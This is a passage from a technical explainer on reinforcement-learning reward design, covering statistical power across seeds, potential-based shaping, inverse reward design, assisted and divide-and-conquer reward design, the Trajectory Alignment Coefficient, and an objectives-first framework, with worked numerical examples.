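Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 20 and that a new design is really 10 points better than the old one. If the designer runs each design n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 20√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 times that. To have an 80% chance of seeing such a difference, the true gain must be 2.80 times that. Setting 2.80 × 20√(2/n) equal to 10 gives

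n = 2 × (2.80 × 20/10)² ≈ 63

runs of each design. A gain of five points would take about 250 runs of each.

Deep reinforcement learning papers have often used five seeds or fewer. With five runs of each design, a designer has only about a 12% chance of detecting the 10-point gain. The observed difference would have to reach about 25 points to be significant, so a designer who did detect the gain would overestimate it by a factor of at least two and a half.

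A designer can save runs by testing every design a few times and then repeating only the best ones. Running ten designs 63 times each takes 630 runs, while running each five times and then the best two another 63 times takes 176. However, the first round may eliminate the best design. The final comparison must use only the new runs, because the two designs' first scores include the luck that got them chosen.

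Patterson and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for comparing two learning algorithms:

1. Choose the performance measure and the length of the experiment.
2. Run each algorithm several times with each of a range of settings, and find its best setting.
3. If the best setting is at the edge of the range, widen the range and repeat the search.
4. Run each algorithm at least 15 more times with its best setting.
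5. Plot the averages with confidence intervals, and add runs if the intervals are wide or overlap.

Fifteen runs would detect the 10-point gain only about 28% of the time, so the last step matters. But adding runs until the intervals separate is optional stopping, which produces false positives. It is safer to estimate the noise from the first round and fix the number of final runs in advance.

Patterson and colleagues also list experimenter bias among the field's problems. They advise researchers to state a clear hypothesis that an experiment could refute, and to try to understand an algorithm rather than show that it is good. They distinguish such studies from demonstrations, which show that something is possible and may need only one impressive run.

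They also urge caution about dropping bad runs. Researchers who study rats in mazes sometimes exclude animals that perform poorly, because known genes cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable reason to discard a run with an unlucky random seed.

Even for a toy problem, the full set of checks is slow. If Hungry Thirsty had this much noise, comparing two rewards 63 times each under DDQN, PPO and A2C would take about 39 hours on the computer Booth and colleagues used, while their participants had 55 minutes. This is a good reason to look for design methods that prevent some of the faults.

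### Defining the reward twice

Booth and colleagues propose that designers write two reward functions. The first defines success at the task and stays fixed. The agent trains on the second, which the designer can tune for each learner, as they would a learning rate.

In Hungry Thirsty, the first function would be [0, 0, 1, 1]. It can be as sparse as the task requires, because no agent has to learn from it. The second function could be any reward that helps a given algorithm keep the agent fed.

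Fitting the second function, the training reward, to one learner then does no harm, as long as people don't reuse it with another. To test whether part of an algorithm helps, a researcher would remove that part, retune the training reward for the reduced version, and compare the two versions by the first function. Patterson and colleagues treat the discount factor in much the same way. When a task has no discounting but the algorithm uses it to learn better, they count the discount factor as a setting of the algorithm and measure performance by the undiscounted return.

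The drawbacks are that designers must tune again for every learner and must rely on the first function. More than half of Booth and colleagues' experts misstated the Hungry Thirsty task even though they could see the correct task metric. In a task without an agreed metric, designers could make the same mistakes in the first function, which is supposed to define success.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

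Potential-based shaping limits how the training reward can differ from the task reward. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, that says roughly how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets the task reward plus a hint of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that these hints are safe. As *Robusta* (2021) restates their theorem, every policy that is optimal with the hints is also optimal without them. Conversely, for any hint that does not have this form, there is some environment and task reward for which no policy that is optimal with the hint is optimal without it. Other hints can still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would have to show that separately.

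The proof works by adding up the hints. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted total is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Everything between the first and last states cancels. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect.

The agent on a grid that earned 1 for each step towards the goal learned to step back and forth. Suppose its hints instead come from a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, with γ = 0.9. From five squares away, a step closer earns a hint of −0.9 × 4 + 5, or 1.4, and the step back earns −0.9 × 5 + 4, or −0.5. Repeating these two steps for ever earns a discounted total of exactly 5. Walking straight to the goal earns hints of 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1, whose discounted total is also 5. The hints therefore favour neither behaviour in the long run, and the original reward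 of −1 per step makes walking to the goal the better choice.

The back-and-forth agent still gains from each round trip, since 1.4 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward. The theorem instead rules out a higher total return from looping.

The guarantee can fail if the potential is not zero at the end of an episode, because the total then depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent may learn to end it in the wrong place. Extensions of the method can also break the guarantee. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers published a way to convert any reward into potential-based form in 2015, and others showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the optimal policy.

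Even correct shaping guarantees only that the optimal policy stays the same. A real learner may stop well short of that policy, and a potential that helps one learner may slow another. If violent lifts count as successes under the task reward, they will under the shaped reward too.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

When designers forget something, it is usually because it never came up in the trials. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who tests a robot on dirt and grass and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while avoiding grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward does not cover, and drives through it.

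Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, in the environments she had in mind:

1. The robot keeps a record of the written reward and of the training environments for which Alice wrote it.
2. It assumes that Alice is a fairly good designer. If her true reward is w, the probability that she would write a given reward is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environments. A larger β means a more reliable designer.
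3. It uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to a probability for each possible true reward.
4. In a new environment, it draws a sample of likely true rewards and picks the route that does best under the worst of them.

Suppose each step loses 1 point, the dirt route takes ten steps, and a shortcut takes six, including two across lava. No training map contained lava, so a lava square could add −10, 0 or 10 points without changing anything Alice saw. On average over these possibilities, the shortcut scores −6, which beats the dirt route's −10. In the worst case the shortcut scores −26, so the cautious robot takes the dirt route.

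Both the inference and the caution are necessary. A robot that planned for the average reward would cross the lava despite its uncertainty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps that were 5% lava. A robot using it avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

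The method would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, because anything unfamiliar might be bad. It requires solving many planning problems, and it can find the true reward only if that reward is in its set of candidate rewards. It also assumes that a designer's errors are random, but most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study had the same habit of rating each state by itself.

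Still, the basic idea fits some of those experts' cases. Participant 23's reward, for example, worked only in the easy layouts. An agent with information about the easy layouts could infer that [0, 0, 1, 1] was also consistent with what the participant had seen. It might then be less likely to stand by the water all day, although nobody has tested this.

### Finding the environment that exposes a flaw

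Caution protects the robot but does not correct the reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses the same uncertainty about the true reward to choose the next test. Its program samples candidate environments at random and picks the one where the designer's next revision should most reduce that uncertainty. The designer sees how the robot behaves there and revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

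The task was a simplified driving problem in which a car had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method produced better reward functions than presenting random environments or environments with the most obstacles close to the car. The most useful environments didn't always look difficult. One was a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward function led to a crash.

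He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. In new test environments, the car broke the fewest of seven driving rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road, when it used rewards designed with the program's help. But in some of the cases that the experts considered the worst failures, the car tailgated or narrowly missed another vehicle without breaking any of the rules. Searching for disagreement about the reward found these cases, which a search for rule violations would have missed.

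A designer in Hungry Thirsty could use this kind of search instead of relying on random layouts. The search works only if the simulator can produce the conditions that matter. For example, searching road layouts won't reveal a problem with icy roads if the simulator has no ice.

Designers can also write a separate reward for each environment, even if it works only there. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses inverse reward design to infer a common reward from these separate rewards. Designers usually have to write one reward that works in every environment, and a change that fixes it for one often makes it work worse in another.

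Thirty people tested the methods on grid maps, and 60 tested them on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average. It also led to 69.8% less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best possible plan) in new environments. The participants came from an online marketplace and were not robotics experts.

The advantage of separate design depended on how the problem was divided. In further tests with five types of terrain, separate design did best when each map contained three or four types. With two, the design task was easy with either method, and with all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem. Separate design saved significant time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

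Ratner and colleagues also showed participants the route the robot was supposed to take. Their experiments therefore tested whether people could turn a known goal into numbers, and would not have caught someone with the wrong goal in mind.

### Scoring a reward before training

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient lets a designer check a reward function without training an agent. Muslimani and colleagues introduced it in their 2025 study of practitioners choosing between rewards. A person says which of two trajectories, or recorded runs, is better, and does this for many pairs. The reward function also ranks each pair, by return. The coefficient is a form of Kendall's tau,

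(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X counts the pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y those that only the person ties. A score of 1 means complete agreement.

In their example, the return is 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten has an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. The reward function therefore ranks this driver above a parked car, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings disagree on this pair and agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

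Rescaling a reward by a positive factor doesn't change its coefficient. Neither does potential-based shaping, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. Computing the coefficient doesn't involve training an agent, so a reward can't score better just because it happens to suit one learner.

In the 2025 study, the coefficient raised the share of correct choices from 65% to 93%, or to 95% when practitioners also saw a plot of the two rankings. With the coefficient alone, their reported workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. However, the "expert" ranking came from the same task metric that decided which reward was better. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking reflects the goal, but it doesn't show that a real expert's ranking would reflect it.

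The extra score that some practitioners saw in the 2026 Lunar Lander study was this coefficient, and there a person did rank the trajectories, by watching videos. Those practitioners reported about 30% less workload, besides writing rewards that led to more landings on the pad. With such small groups, the difference in landing rates was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042). The results for the 11 final rewards show how far to trust the score:

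| Coefficient | Landing rates, from lowest coefficient to highest |
|---|---|
| 0.24 to 0.42 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 0.61 to 0.68 | 0%, 100%, 99%, 0% |
| 0.73 to 0.81 | 17%, 60%, 100%, 99% |

A low coefficient was a reliable warning, but a fairly high one did not guarantee success. The reward with a coefficient of 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. Agents trained on it landed on the pad only 17% of the time, possibly because such a sparse reward is hard to learn from, or because it gave just as many points for a safe landing elsewhere. Designers still need to train agents to find out whether a reward with a high coefficient works.

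### Can an alignment score be overfitted?

The coefficient is itself a score from a limited sample, so a designer who keeps adjusting a reward to raise the coefficient could overfit that sample. In the Lunar Lander study, participants who saw the coefficient changed their eight weights 44 times on average. They watched 15 pairs of videos, chosen at random from 148 that the expert had judged.

Fifteen pairs would be too few to evaluate a reward with eight adjustable weights. If someone labelled 15 typical pairs by tossing a coin, there would be a 60% chance that some choice of weights agreed with every label. A perfect coefficient on 15 pairs would therefore be weak evidence that the reward captured anyone's preferences. With 148 pairs, the chance of fitting random labels perfectly is practically zero.

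No study appears to have tested directly whether designers overfit the coefficient. The nearest evidence comes from the 2025 paper, in which Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 rewards for Hungry Thirsty on small sets of trajectories and on a set of 1,200. The average correlation between the small-set rankings and the ranking from all 1,200 was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. So a small set gives a usable score for rewards written without reference to it, but this might not hold for rewards that someone has adjusted to do well on that set.

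In the 2026 paper, Muslimani and colleagues also had a program choose the weights by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. For the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the program learned from comparisons of laps in 19 cars. Agents trained with the resulting reward then drove all 552 cars in the game, averaging 270.7 seconds per lap, compared with 276.0 under the game's default training reward. The reward worked beyond the 19 sampled cars, but the program had little room to overfit because it set only one weight and had 1,429 comparisons to learn from.

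In Lunar Lander, the same method set eight reward weights from the 148 pairs. Agents trained on that reward landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% under the environment's own reward. Overfitting could explain part of that gap, but so could preferences that leave out something important, or a reward that is hard to learn from. Researchers could easily test for overfitting directly by letting designers raise the coefficient on half of the expert's pairs, then computing it on the other half.

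### Starting from objectives

Adjusting weights cannot fix a reward that has no term for something important. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, August 2026) describes how to choose the terms first. The designer lists the task's objectives and asks why each one matters until reaching a fundamental objective. For instance, "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost", and "drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". The designer then finds a measure for each fundamental objective, such as the cost of the trip in dollars.

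This usually produces too many measures, some of them redundant. The designer draws a graph of which measures cause which, and an algorithm picks the cheapest set that covers every measure that matters. A measure counts as covered if it is in the set or if all its direct causes are covered.

A program can set the weights of the terms in a score by asking a person to choose between invented outcomes, such as a faster trip and a smoother one. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights. The program designs each question to rule out about half of those that remain, so the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

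To guard against gaming, Shi and Knox also suggest using several measures for the same objective, chosen so that an agent can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants. For example, a walking robot scored on speed, gait and effort would have trouble doing well on all three by hopping backwards.

The framework directly addresses the habit of rewarding whatever looks good at the moment, but so far it has no experiments behind it. It assumes that the designer knows which measures cause which. One of its examples uses peak acceleration to measure collisions, so a car that rolled slowly into a pedestrian would score well.

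It also relies on people answering consistently. Each answer permanently removes some weights, so a single mistake can remove the right ones. If a person gave the wrong answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 30 questions would be about 79%. People may well be less reliable than that, since even the raters in the BIRD study did not always agree with their own earlier ratings.
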